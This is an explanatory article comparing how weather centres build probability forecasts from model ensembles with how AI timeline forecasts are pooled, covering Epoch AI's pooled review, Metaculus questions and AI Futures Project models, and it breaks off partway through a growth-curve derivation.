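# Weather Ensemble Forecasting as a Model for Combining AI Timeline Forecasts

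## How weather centres turn many model runs into probabilities

Weather centres have been turning sets of forecasts into probabilities for more than thirty years. People who forecast when artificial intelligence will match human ability have many models and judgments to combine. Whether they can use the weather centres' method depends on how it works and which properties of the atmosphere it relies on.

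An ensemble is a set of forecasts of the same thing, made with varied starting data, parameters or models, and considered together. Each forecast is called a member, and the spread is how much the members differ, usually given as a standard deviation. An ensemble does not require a computer. Sivillo (1997) counts the Allied weather forecast for D-Day as an early ensemble because it drew on three independent teams that used different techniques. A modern ensemble starts with a single model, run many times.

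### Stepping the atmosphere forward

A weather model represents the atmosphere as numbers for wind, temperature, humidity and pressure at every point of a grid around the globe, at many heights. The model uses these numbers to compute how fast each quantity is changing, then moves each one forward by that rate times a short interval. It produces a ten-day forecast by repeating this step many times, starting each time from the previous result.

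The first state in the chain is an estimate. Because observations leave large gaps, centres blend them with a short forecast made from the previous estimate. The blend, called the analysis, always contains errors, which carry forward through the chain.

What happens to them then is easiest to see in a model far simpler than the atmosphere. Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, reduced convection in a layer of fluid to three equations:

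dX/dt = 10(Y − X)
dY/dt = 28X − Y − XZ
dZ/dt = XY − (8/3)Z

Here X measures the strength of the convection, and Y and Z describe the temperature pattern. The equations contain nothing random, yet the computed solution switched between two directions of circulation at irregular intervals and showed no sign of repeating. Lorenz then took the successive peaks of Z, replaced the relation between one peak and the next with an idealised rule, and found that a small error ε in the first value grows to 2^k × ε after k peaks. He concluded that predicting the weather sufficiently far ahead is "impossible by any method" without exact knowledge of the present. He could not determine from three equations how far ahead that was, and allowed anything from a few days to a few centuries.

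Doubling has an awkward arithmetic. Let e0 be the starting error and T the doubling time, so that

e(t) = e0 × 2^(t/T).

With an illustrative T of 2 days, an error of 1 unit grows to 2 units by day 2, 4 by day 4 and 2^5 = 32 by day 10. If better satellites halved the starting error, the error would reach 32 units on day 12 instead. Each further halving would add another two days, so gaining ten days would require a starting error 32 times smaller.

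Real errors level off once the forecast is no closer to the truth than a randomly chosen weather map. Their growth rate also varies from day to day, which matters more for the design of an ensemble. Palmer (2018), in *The ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System*, points out that in any nonlinear system the growth of a small error depends on the starting state. Single forecasts are useful for up to about two weeks on average, but in October 1987 forecasters missed a violent storm over southern England only hours before it struck. Users needed a sign that this particular situation was unstable and some picture of what it might turn into, which an average error bar could not have given them.

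### From one forecast to many

In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Epstein tried to forecast the probability distribution directly, using equations for its mean, variances and other statistics. Barkmeijer, Buizza and colleagues (2013), in *20 years of ensemble prediction at ECMWF*, attribute the failure of this method partly to how fast the problem grows once the equations go beyond the mean. A model with a million variables has a million means but about 500 billion variances and covariances.

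In 1974, Cecil Leith proposed the alternative of running the ordinary model from several plausible starting states and treating the results as samples from the distribution. He showed that the average of these runs is more accurate than the single unperturbed forecast (the control), provided that the small changes to the starting state (the perturbations) represent the errors the analysis is likely to contain.

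Averaging runs with different starting points improves a forecast only if the differences reflect actual errors in the analysis. Toth and Kalnay (1995), in *Ensemble Forecasting at NMC and the Breeding Method*, explain this with a storm whose centre the analysis has misplaced. They add a small shift in the direction of that error to one run and subtract it from another, so one starts nearer the truth and the other further away. Because error growth slows as errors get large, the better run's forecast improves more than the worse run's deteriorates, and the average of the two is more accurate than the unshifted control run. But if the analysis had no error in the direction of the shift, averaging makes the forecast worse.

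In November 1985, the UK Met Office began making real-time ensemble forecasts for a month ahead, using seven runs started from analyses 12 hours apart. Palmer, who helped to build that system, believes it was the first of its kind. Colleagues resisted extending the idea to forecasts of a few days. They argued that computing time should go into making a single forecast as good as possible, which would eventually eliminate the occasional disastrous one.

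Two centres began producing ensemble forecasts within a fortnight of each other. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produced its first ensemble on 24 November 1992. It consisted of one control and 32 perturbed ten-day forecasts, making 33 members in all (Molteni, Buizza and colleagues, 1996, *The ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System*). At first the centre issued ensembles only on Fridays, Saturdays and Sundays, but by 2012 it was running 51 members twice a day.

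The American centre, then the National Meteorological Center and now part of the National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP), started daily ensembles on 7 December 1992. *Operational Ensemble Prediction at the National Meteorological Center* (Tracton and Kalnay, 1993) describes how it found the computing time. Its supercomputer was nearly full, so it had to lower the resolution of existing runs to add more. Doubling the grid spacing from 105 to 210 km made the model about nine times faster. In 39 trial forecasts, coarsening the grid after day five made almost no difference to skill averaged over days six to ten. With the time saved, the centre made five runs a day and pooled them with older runs that still covered the forecast period, which gave 14 members.

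### Choosing the starting errors

In 1979, Tony Hollingsworth at ECMWF tried the obvious way to perturb an analysis, which is to add random noise of about the right size. The noise died away because weather models smooth out fine detail to keep their calculations stable. As a result, the ensemble members stayed close together when they should have drifted apart.

A second difficulty would remain even in a less heavily smoothed model. An atmospheric state can be perturbed in roughly as many directions as the model has variables, but errors grow quickly in only a few of them, and those few change with the weather. A few dozen random perturbations will mostly miss these directions, so the ensemble may show a small spread even when the weather is hard to predict. ECMWF's *IFS Documentation CY28r1 Part V Ensemble Prediction System* describes this as a problem of credibility, since users cannot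 tell whether the members agree because the weather is predictable or because the perturbations sampled it badly.

ECMWF therefore directly computed the starting errors that would grow most. Over a day or two, the later error δ1 is a nearly linear function of a small starting error δ0, so δ1 = Aδ0, where the matrix A depends on the weather during that period. The squared size of the later error is δ0ᵀAᵀAδ0. Among starting errors of equal size, the ones that end up largest are the leading eigenvectors of AᵀA, called the singular vectors of A. The centre measured size by energy, built its perturbations from these vectors, and added them to the analysis. For a real weather model, A is far too large to write down, so ECMWF used an iterative routine that repeatedly applies a linearised copy of the model and its adjoint (in effect, the transpose of A) to find the leading vectors.

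Such errors can grow even when every natural mode of the linearised flow is decaying. Suppose two decaying modes have nearly the same shape, and the starting error is the small difference between them. At first the two modes almost cancel. But one decays faster, so they cancel less and the error grows for a while before it too decays.

NCEP's method needs no adjoint. Toth and Kalnay called it breeding, and it works as a loop:

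1. Add a small arbitrary perturbation to the analysis.
2. Run the model for about a day, once with the perturbation and once without.
3. Subtract one result from the other.
4. Shrink the difference to the size of the original perturbation.
5. Add it to the next day's analysis, and go back to step 2.

Each pass through the loop shrinks the decaying parts of the perturbation relative to the growing parts, so after three or four days the fast-growing patterns dominate, whatever the initial perturbation was. The loop imitates real analysis errors, which grow during each short forecast until new observations reduce them. NCEP both added and subtracted each bred vector, so each loop produced two ensemble members.

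Supporters of the two methods argued for years. Toth and Kalnay held that bred vectors resemble the errors in an analysis because their growth is sustained, whereas singular vectors pick out errors that grow only briefly and are less likely to be present. Breeding also needed much less computing. Palmer replied that breeding shrinks the whole error pattern evenly, while observations correct large-scale errors strongly and leave the finest scales almost untouched.

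Palmer's evidence is a comparison for 2016 in which the spread of ECMWF's ensemble matched its typical error, while the NCEP and Met Office ensembles, neither of which used singular vectors, had too little spread. Those systems differ in many other ways, and Palmer concedes that the comparison is not decisive. A test within ECMWF's own system is stronger evidence. Without singular vectors, its spread was much too small, even though the centre was by then also taking perturbations from an ensemble of data assimilations, which repeats the whole process of estimating the starting state with varied inputs.

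### Random changes to the physics

The early ECMWF ensembles perturbed only the starting conditions, and their spread was somewhat too small by day seven in middle latitudes and far too small by day three in the tropics. Larger starting perturbations would have fixed the spread on day seven but made it too large on day one. The ensembles also needed to account for errors in the model itself.

Much of that error comes from processes smaller than a grid box, such as thunderstorms, turbulence and the drag of mountains on the air. The model replaces each with a formula for its average effect, known as a parametrisation. One way to represent the uncertainty is to vary the constants in these formulas from member to member. Palmer thought this "quite preposterous", because the formulas rest on drastic approximations and changing a constant leaves the approximation in place. Martin Miller, a colleague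 at ECMWF, objected that the formulas for cloud, radiation and turbulence have to balance one another, so changing one alone upsets the balance.

Their solution was to leave the formulas alone and randomise their combined effect. If D is the part of the change that the grid resolves and P is the total from all the parametrisations, the model steps forward with

dx/dt = D + (1 + r)P,

where r is a random number that differs between members and varies over the map and through the forecast. A refined version of the scheme improved probability forecasts in the tropics by about four days, meaning that a forecast became as good as one made four days nearer the event had been before.

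Multiplying P by a random number cannot restore a process that P leaves out altogether. Such an omission is a structural error, an error that comes from a model's form or assumptions and that changing its starting data or parameters does not remove. Palmer suspects model error of this broad kind when seasonal rainfall forecasts prove unreliable. Some forecasters also pool models from different institutions, hoping that those models do not share the same faults.

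### Counting members

Weather centres calculate a probability by counting ensemble members. If 18 of 51 members have rain in a given city on Saturday, the forecast probability of rain is 18/51, or 35%. Every member gets the same weight because the centre has no reason in advance to think one is more likely than another. Even if the members were perfect independent draws, this estimate would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and the smallest nonzero probability possible with 51 members is about 2%. Any fault in the members' spread also affects the probabilities, so centres check the forecasts against what later happens.

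Barkmeijer and colleagues describe a warning system for the Dutch railways that counts the ensemble members with more than a set amount of snow anywhere in the Netherlands. It alerts the railway once the probability passes 10%, which takes six of the 51 members. The railway then considers running fewer trains. It accepts some false alarms because an extra half-hour wait is better than leaving passengers stranded for much of a day. In general, a user should act when the probability exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss it would prevent. If preparing costs a twentieth of the loss, any chance above 5% justifies it, even if a single best forecast would not predict the event.

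### Ensembles from machine learning

Since 2023, neural networks trained on past weather have overtaken physics-based ensembles on most measures. The first successful networks each gave a single forecast. They were trained to minimise squared error, which rewards predicting the average of all possible outcomes, so they produced blurred maps that matched no weather that could occur. Running such a network from slightly different starting conditions gives a poor ensemble. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) tried this in *GenCast* with an earlier Google DeepMind model, and the ensemble was consistently overconfident even after they added extra noise.

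GenCast puts the randomness inside the forecast. It is a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. For each 12-hour step, it starts with pure noise and repeatedly refines it into a weather state that could plausibly follow the previous two. Thirty steps make a 15-day forecast, and repeating the process with new noise produces another ensemble member. The team also perturbed the starting states using an ensemble of data assimilations. In a test on 2019 weather, a 50-member GenCast ensemble scored better than ECMWF's 50-member ensemble on 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of variable, height and lead time. Generating one member took eight minutes on a single chip.

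*AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) describes ECMWF's own network ensemble, which feeds random numbers into the network's internal layers. ECMWF trains the network on a score for whole ensembles, the continuous ranked probability score. The score is roughly the members' average distance from what happened minus half the average distance between members, so an ensemble does best when its members land close to the outcome without bunching together. Training uses only two or four members at a time, but the trained network can generate any number. It outperformed ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on most variables and lead times up to about two weeks. Its members still start from the physics-based ensemble's perturbed initial states, including the perturbations made with singular vectors.

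Google DeepMind's next system, FGN, took a similar approach. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) trained four networks from different random starting points and drew 14 members from each. The four networks represent uncertainty about the model. Within each network, 32 new random numbers at every step change how it computes. The team compares this to the random physics of conventional models. FGN's probability score was on average 6.5% better than GenCast's, and its three-day forecasts of tropical cyclone tracks were about as accurate as GenCast's two-day forecasts. When the team ran one of the networks on the weather of 2022, they noticed that its forecasts were unstable and retrained it from another random starting point.

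A score that treats each place separately does not guarantee that a member makes sense as a whole map, which matters to a user who wants the total rainfall over a river basin. Alet and colleagues think that FGN's maps make sense as wholes because only 32 random numbers drive all the variation in about 87 million outputs. *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026) uses many more random numbers and instead adds a second term to the training score, which compares forecast and observed weather at each spatial scale. All these networks learn their spread from decades of recorded weather, but forecasters have no such record for the arrival of human-level AI.

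The speed of neural networks also makes larger ensembles possible. In *Huge Ensembles Part I*, Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2024) trained 29 networks separately and planned 256 perturbed starts for each, or 7,424 members. Simple random noise again gave too little spread in such networks, so they returned to bred vectors, a method NCEP had already dropped. They wanted to study extreme weather, which small ensembles often miss. An event that occurs in one run in a thousand should appear about seven times among 7,424 members, but a 51-member ensemble would miss it 19 times out of 20.

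## How AI timeline models and judgments are pooled

An AI timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date when AI will reach a stated level of ability or effect. Most of these forecasts concern either artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most or all cognitive work, or transformative AI, which would change the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Several groups have pooled such forecasts, but few people in the field have borrowed methods from weather forecasting.

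Vipul Naik looked for general lessons in *Lessons from weather forecasting and its history for forecasting as a domain* (2014), a post on the forum LessWrong. Naik divides the history of weather prediction into problems of theory, measurement and computation, and theory came first. In 1922 Lewis Fry Richardson published a six-hour forecast that had taken six weeks to compute by hand. It was badly wrong, but Richardson still trusted the method because its physics was sound. The first successful computer forecast, in 1950, took 24 hours to simulate 24 hours of weather. Naik mentions both single-model and multi-model ensembles but applies neither to AI.

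AI forecasters have no counterpart to Richardson's equations. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, compares the two fields directly. Weather forecasting has competing research groups, national agencies and decades of refinement, while AGI forecasts based on computing power come from a handful of models and modellers. The RAND team expects a "portfolio" of statistical models, adjusted by human analysts, if AGI turns out to be only months or a few years away, but it takes its precedent from quantitative finance rather than weather forecasting.

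The methods used to pool AI timeline forecasts come from research on combining expert opinion rather than from weather forecasting. *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019), a review of that research, treats pooling as choosing a function that combines several forecasts into one. Better individual forecasts or a better function can improve the result. People pooling AI timelines have mostly chosen between two functions.

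### Two pooling rules

Suppose n forecasters give probabilities p1 to pn for the same event, and their weights w1 to wn add up to 1. The linear pool is the weighted average of the probabilities:

p = w1p1 + w2p2 + … + wnpn

The geometric mean of odds first turns each probability into odds, o = p/(1 − p). It then averages the logarithms of the odds, which amounts to multiplying powers of them, and converts the result O back to a probability:

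O = o1^w1 × o2^w2 × … × on^wn

p = O/(1 + O)

The linear pool of two equally weighted forecasts of 1% and 50% is 25.5%. Their odds are 1/99 and 1, so the geometric mean of the odds is the square root of 1/99, or about 0.10, which converts to a probability of about 9%. If the first forecaster drops from 1% to 0.01%, the linear pool barely moves, to 25.0%, while the probability from the geometric mean of odds falls to about 1%. This change of opinion is large on the odds scale because it reduces the first forecaster's odds by a factor of about 100.

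The pooling rules also respond differently to new evidence. Suppose both forecasters see evidence that, by Bayes' rule, should multiply their odds by four. Their forecasts rise to 3.9% and 80%. The geometric mean of the odds also rises by a factor of four, so pooling before or after the update gives the same result. The order matters for the linear pool. Averaging the new forecasts gives 42%, but updating the old pool of 25.5% gives 58%. These results agree only if the weights also shift towards the forecaster who had found the evidence less surprising. That shift makes sense if each weight is the probability that the forecaster's view of the world is correct, in which case the linear pool follows from the rules of probability.

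Weather centres use the linear pool when they count members. A single member either has rain on Saturday or does not, so it gives rain a probability of 1 or 0. In the earlier example of 18 wet members out of 51, each weighted 1/51, the pool is

18 × (1/51) × 1 + 33 × (1/51) × 0 = 35%.

The same count works for any event that a forecaster can check in each member's forecast. *Ensemble Forecasting*, a Penn State meteorology course page, uses the example of a temperature of 90°F. The geometric mean of odds would fail here because a member that forecasts rain gives it infinite odds and a dry member gives it odds of zero, and the product of the two is undefined.

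Applied to whole distributions over dates, the linear pool keeps the forecasters' disagreement as part of the uncertainty. If forecaster i has mean date μi and standard deviation σi, and μ is the weighted mean of those dates, then

pooled variance = Σ wi σi² + Σ wi (μi − μ)².

Pooling two equally weighted forecasts with means of 2030 and 2050, each with a standard deviation of five years, gives a standard deviation of about 11 years. The pooled variance is the average variance within the forecasts plus the variance between their means. The variance between the means corresponds to the spread of a weather ensemble. The average variance within the forecasts has no counterpart there, because each ensemble member is a single outcome with no uncertainty of its own.

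In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Toby Ord presents forecasts that Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil made in 2023 for the year in which AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions overlapped a good deal. Ord thinks a mixture of the three, which is a linear pool, would be a reasonable choice for a reader. He argues that when well-informed people keep disagreeing, nobody is justified in being confident in a narrow range of years.

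### Epoch AI's pool of ten forecasts

The most detailed public example is a 2023 review by Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla for the research group Epoch AI. Their collection of forecasts looks rather like a weather ensemble that combines models from different institutions, though they do not mention weather. Most of the forecasts date from 2022 or earlier, but the review remains useful because Epoch published enough detail for readers to redo the arithmetic.

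Five of the forecasts came from explicit models:

- Cotra's biological anchors model estimates the computation needed to train transformative AI by comparison with nature. Its estimates run from about 10^24 operations, at the low end for one human lifetime, to 10^52, at the high end for the whole of evolution. It then projects when somebody could afford that much.
- Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors treat the history of AI research as a run of failed trials. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of success after n failures at 1/(n + 2). Since that makes the very first trial a coin toss, Davidson uses versions of the rule with a lower starting chance.
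- The insights-based model starts from a guess at what share of the necessary discoveries researchers have already made, and assumes that the rest will arrive at the steady pace seen since 1945.
- The whole brain emulation model dates the point at which computers could run a scanned human brain.
- The phase transitions model works from the number of economic doublings between past changes in the mode of production.

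The other five were judgments. One came from a survey of 738 AI researchers by the AI Impacts project, and another was the October 2022 forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform. A third came from eight members of Samotsvety, a team with a strong record in forecasting contests. The last two were the personal forecasts of Cotra and of Holden Karnofsky, who writes on transformative AI.

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Weight |
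|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 8% | 47% | 78% | 0.50 |
| Semi-informative priors | 6% | 11% | 20% | 0.28 |
| Insights-based model | 4% | 8% | 15% | 0.03 |
| Whole brain emulation | 1% | 25% | 88% | 0.03 |
| Phase transitions | 3% | 8% | 21% | 0.16 |
| **Models, linear pool** | **8%** | **27%** | **54%** | |
| AI Impacts survey | 12% | 40% | 74% | 0.08 |
| Metaculus | 29% | 63% | 83% | 0.23 |
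| Samotsvety | 28% | 60% | 89% | 0.40 |
| Cotra, personal | 15% | 60% | 97% | 0.17 |
| Karnofsky, personal | 24% | 44% | 67% | 0.12 |
| **Judgments, geometric mean of odds** | **25%** | **57%** | **88%** | |

Each weight is the average of estimates by eight Epoch staff. They estimated how likely each model's assumptions and method were to be essentially accurate, and how likely the forecaster behind each judgment was to be well calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply.

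Most of the original forecasts gave probabilities for only a few dates, so Epoch fitted a smooth curve, the gamma distribution, to each. Its density at a waiting time of t years is proportional to t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ), and Epoch chose k and θ to fit the known points. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), an earlier expert survey, had treated its respondents' answers the same way.

Fitting a curve to a forecaster's estimates can produce probabilities the forecaster never gave. Karnofsky had put the probability of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Epoch fitted a gamma curve to the last two points and ignored the first, and the resulting curve gives 24% by 2030. Epoch warned readers that the extrapolation would miss important parts of what Karnofsky believed. A gamma curve also eventually rises to 100%, so it leaves no probability that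 transformative AI never arrives.

The judgments' 57% for 2050 is easy to reproduce. In the order of the table, the odds are 0.67, 1.70, 1.50, 1.50 and 0.79, and their natural logarithms are −0.405, 0.532, 0.405, 0.405 and −0.241. Then

0.08(−0.405) + 0.23(0.532) + 0.40(0.405) + 0.17(0.405) + 0.12(−0.241) = 0.292.

The pooled odds are e^0.292 = 1.34, which gives a probability of 1.34/2.34, or 57%. A linear pool of the same five numbers also gives 57%. The choice of pooling rule makes little difference when forecasts are this close together. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a similar result for 289 machine learning researchers, whose pooled forecast reached 50% in 2060 with only small variations between methods.

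Averaging the models' figures in the table gives about 6%, 29% and 51%, slightly different from the published 8%, 27% and 54%. Epoch pooled the fitted curves, which do not pass exactly through the tabulated points.

The published medians are 2089 for the models and 2045 for the judgments. The difference between the two pooling rules explains little of this 44-year gap. Applying the geometric mean of odds to the tabulated model figures gives 24% by 2050 and 51% by 2100, so the median would still fall close to the end of the century. The gap is mainly due to the judgments having earlier dates for AI than most of the models.

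One staff member gave the biological anchors model a weight of 0.83, and another gave it 0.14. The five models' pooled probability by 2050 is 41% with the first person's weights and 16% with the second's. Epoch cautioned that its results were sensitive to the weights and even more sensitive to the choice of pooling rule, but for 2050, at least, the weights make the bigger difference.

### Are the models rival hypotheses?

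Epoch chose the linear pool for models because each "starts from different assumptions". It wrote the probability of transformative AI as a sum, with one term per model:

P(TAI) = P(A1) × P(TAI | A1) + … + P(A5) × P(TAI | A5)

Ai stands for the assumptions of model i, and Epoch used the staff's weights for P(Ai). In Epoch's view, the judgments were different because each forecaster had already taken everything into account, so it pooled them using what it called forecasting best practice.

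The formula is the law of total probability, and it holds only if exactly one of the five sets of assumptions is true, but several could be true at once. Biological anchors and whole brain emulation both depend on computing power becoming cheaper, and both could be right, since the ability to emulate a brain in the 2060s would not stop somebody from training a transformative system earlier. Semi-informative priors describe what a person should believe if they know almost nothing about AI except how long and how hard people have tried to build it. Someone could start there and then update on Cotra's estimates of computation. The two models would then be steps in one argument, so it makes little sense to treat them as competitors.

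The five models also don't cover every possibility. Epoch scaled their weights to add up to 1, which leaves no weight for the possibility that all five are wrong. If the staff had reserved 30% for it, the pooled probability for 2050 would be 0.7 × 27%, or 19%, plus 0.3 times whatever probability applies in that case. Nobody has a model for that last probability, so the total could be anywhere from 19% to 49%.

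Epoch told readers not to take the weights literally as probabilities and called them a rough approximation of the models' "relative trustworthiness". Used this way, a linear pool is a sensible compromise that keeps a wide disagreement visible. But on this reading, 27% by 2050 summarises how far eight people trusted five models, and the laws of probability no longer single it out as the right summary. Weather centres avoid this problem because they have no reason to trust one ensemble member more than another.

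Forecasters can also combine considerations earlier, inside a single model. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) does this with simulations, and argues that so many considerations are hard to weigh together without a quantitative framework.

### How Metaculus forms a crowd forecast

Metaculus users enter probabilities directly instead of trading as they would on a prediction market. The platform publishes a Community Prediction based on the median of their forecasts, with recent forecasts weighted more heavily. A weighted median is the forecast at which the weights, added up from the lowest forecast to the highest, reach half their total.

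Three equally weighted forecasts of 10%, 20% and 90% have a median of 20%, while the linear pool gives 40% and the geometric mean of odds 39%. If the highest forecast rises from 90% to 99%, the median doesn't change, but the linear pool rises to 43% and the geometric mean of odds to 58%. The median therefore limits the effect of a few extreme entries on a site that anyone can join, but it does so even when an extreme forecaster is better informed. Giving recent forecasts more weight keeps those made before the latest news from dominating. If the 90% forecast were recent enough to carry more than half the weight, the median would be 90%.

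Metaculus has also computed a Metaculus Prediction, which gives more weight to users who have done well in the past. It then extremises the result, pushing it towards 0% or 100% to offset what the platform regards as systematic human biases.

Two Metaculus questions concern AGI. In the second half of 2026, the median forecast for the first "weakly general" AI system was 3 September 2027, based on about 1,800 forecasters, and the middle half of the distribution ran from September 2026 to November 2029. For the first "general" system, the median from about 1,900 forecasters was 8 November 2030, and the middle half ran from March 2028 to October 2036. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the median for the "general" system was 50 years away in 2020. By February 2026 it was 2033, two years later than it had been twelve months before.

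The three-year gap between the two medians comes from the wording of the questions. The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote in 2023 that the weaker question requires a single system that can, among other things, explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and solve the maths section of the SAT, a US college admissions test, from images. The stronger question has four conditions, one of which involves robotics. 80,000 Hours considers that definition too strict because robotics lags behind other abilities, so an AI that could do most remote work might still fail. It also considers the definition too loose because the criteria don't require long independent projects or new scientific ideas, so meeting them wouldn't show that an AI could do most remote jobs.

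### One event or several

All 51 members of a weather ensemble forecast the same quantities at the same places and times. Similarly, the formulas above apply only if every p is the probability of the same event. If one person gives the chance of rain in Amsterdam and another gives the chance of snow in Oslo, the average of their numbers is not the probability of any event.

AI forecasts often predict different events. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) reports that the forecaster Misha Yagudin knew of at least five working definitions of "human-level AGI" alone. Epoch's ten forecasts included one for brain emulation and one from Samotsvety for a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test, in which an expert-assisted opponent tries to expose the machine. Because of these differences, Epoch told readers to take its pooled dates with "an extra pinch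 of salt".

A forecast can depend heavily on how the event is defined. In a survey of AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2023 and published in 2025, the median date for machines outdoing people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Sarma and colleagues explain part of the gap by noting that full automation requires businesses to adopt the technology as well as somebody to invent it. 80,000 Hours is less sure that the answers make sense, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks. Respondents may have pictured a few jobs, such as the priesthood, staying with humans, or they may not have thought the questions through. In either case, pooling answers to the two questions would produce a date somewhere in the 69 years between the medians, depending mostly on how many people had answered each question.

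Sarma and colleagues report that rewording a question can shift estimates by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition of the event stays the same.

Forecasts from individuals need the same care because they can be for different events. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Forethought contrasts this with Erdil's median of 2045, but Erdil's date is for the full automation of remote work.

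Other forecasts fall between Amodei's dates and Erdil's, and they also use their own definitions of advanced AI. Forethought gives Kokotajlo's median as 2030, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord's median is 2038, for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

Amodei and Erdil may disagree less than their dates suggest, because the dates are for different events. AI that is better than almost everyone at almost everything could appear in 2027, and employers could still take many years to hand over the last remote jobs to it. Finding out how far they differ would require asking both about the same event.

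## Whether the forecasts differ in the ways that matter

Even when forecasters predict exactly the same event, pooling their forecasts cancels errors only where those errors differ, so their source matters. In a forecasting model, errors can come from the starting state, the parameters (the constants that set how fast things change) or the structure (the equations).

### Starting state, parameters and structure

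All three appear in a very small model that Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project set out in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). It predicts the arrival of an Automated Coder, AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model tracks coding uplift, U, which is the factor by which AI speeds those engineers up, and assumes that U − 1 doubles every D months. If U* is the uplift at which an Automated Coder arrives, the wait in months is

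t = D × log2((U* − 1)/(U − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median estimates in August 2026 were U = 2, D = 5 months and U* = 20. Raising U − 1 from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder around May 2028.

The starting state is U, and nobody knows it well. Kokotajlo takes a rough lower bound of 1.04 from a study by METR, a research group that tests AI systems, while a survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4. The wait is 44 months with the first value and 13 months with the second. The parameter is D, the time U − 1 takes to double. The Anthropic surveys imply a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would shorten Kokotajlo's wait to 15 months, while a doubling time of ten months would lengthen it to 42. The structural assumption is that U − 1 keeps doubling at a steady rate. The AI Futures Project's full model replaces this with doublings that speed up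 as coding approaches full automation.

Lorenz's argument for worrying about the starting state does not apply to a model like this. If Kokotajlo's estimate of U − 1 is too high by a factor of two, the date moves by one doubling time, or five months, and the error grows no further. Weather centres also know most of their equations, whereas AI forecasters disagree about the growth rates and which equations to use. AI forecasters can still use a more general idea that doesn't depend on chaos, which is to run the model with many values of any uncertain input that affects the answer.

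### Running a timeline model thousands of times

The AI Futures Project's full model, first published in December 2025, starts from projections of the leading AI company's computing power and human workforce. The original version estimates how capable an AI must be to automate coding by extrapolating METR's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a person needs) that AI can complete at a given success rate. The model then simulates AI speeding up the research that produces better AI, first by coding and then through "research taste", which covers choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. Each run draws the uncertain parameters from distributions that a forecaster chose and produces one date for each milestone. The forecaster calculates probabilities by counting runs, as a weather centre counts ensemble members.

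Climate scientists call such a set of runs a perturbed-parameter ensemble. Palmer's objection to varying the constants in a weather model, that doing so leaves the bad approximation in place, applies here too. A further difficulty is that the distributions rest partly on guesses. The AI Futures Project has data for some parameters and describes the rest as intuitive guesses. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* also mixes the two. It takes the constants of its scaling law, which relates a model's size and training data to its performance, from published estimates. But its estimate of how much text a judge must read to tell an AI's work from an expert's comes from a poll of Epoch's own staff, with an 80% interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens (word fragments).

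A guess about one parameter can shift a forecast by years. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he had cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa reports that changing just one of the 33 parameters he counted in the full model could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter controls whether each doubling of the time horizon comes more easily than the last.

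Sometimes a measurement can replace a guess. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested the experimental part of research taste on eight AI research problems. The AI being tested only designed experiments and interpreted results, while the same separate coding agent ran the experiments every time. Human experts worked under the same conditions. The AI's score was the computing time the best expert needed to reach a given result, divided by the time the AI needed. Among frontier models since December 2025, this score had doubled with every 4.6-point gain on an index of general AI capability, whereas Kokotajlo's parameters implied a doubling about every 8 points.

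Jaffe and Sherburn then ran the AI Futures Model 10,000 times with Kokotajlo's August 2026 distributions, and again with their own rate substituted. The share of runs in which better taste alone makes AI research accelerate rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. With 10,000 runs, the sampling error on the 51% is about half a percentage point, so the ensemble was easily large enough, but its result depended on one forecaster's opinion about one number. The new number is uncertain too, since the test problems are quick to check and run on a single chip, and the substitution assumes that AI gets better at choosing problems as fast as at designing experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn call the exercise a naive extrapolation.

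### A growth curve that fixed the date

The AI Futures Project's earlier model, published in April 2025 with the scenario *AI 2027*, had a worse version of this problem. One of its methods started from a time horizon of 15 minutes and asked when the horizon would reach the level of a "superhuman coder", a somewhat stronger milestone than the Automated Coder. The forecasters put 40–45% of their weight on a curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, n doublings take

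4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months.

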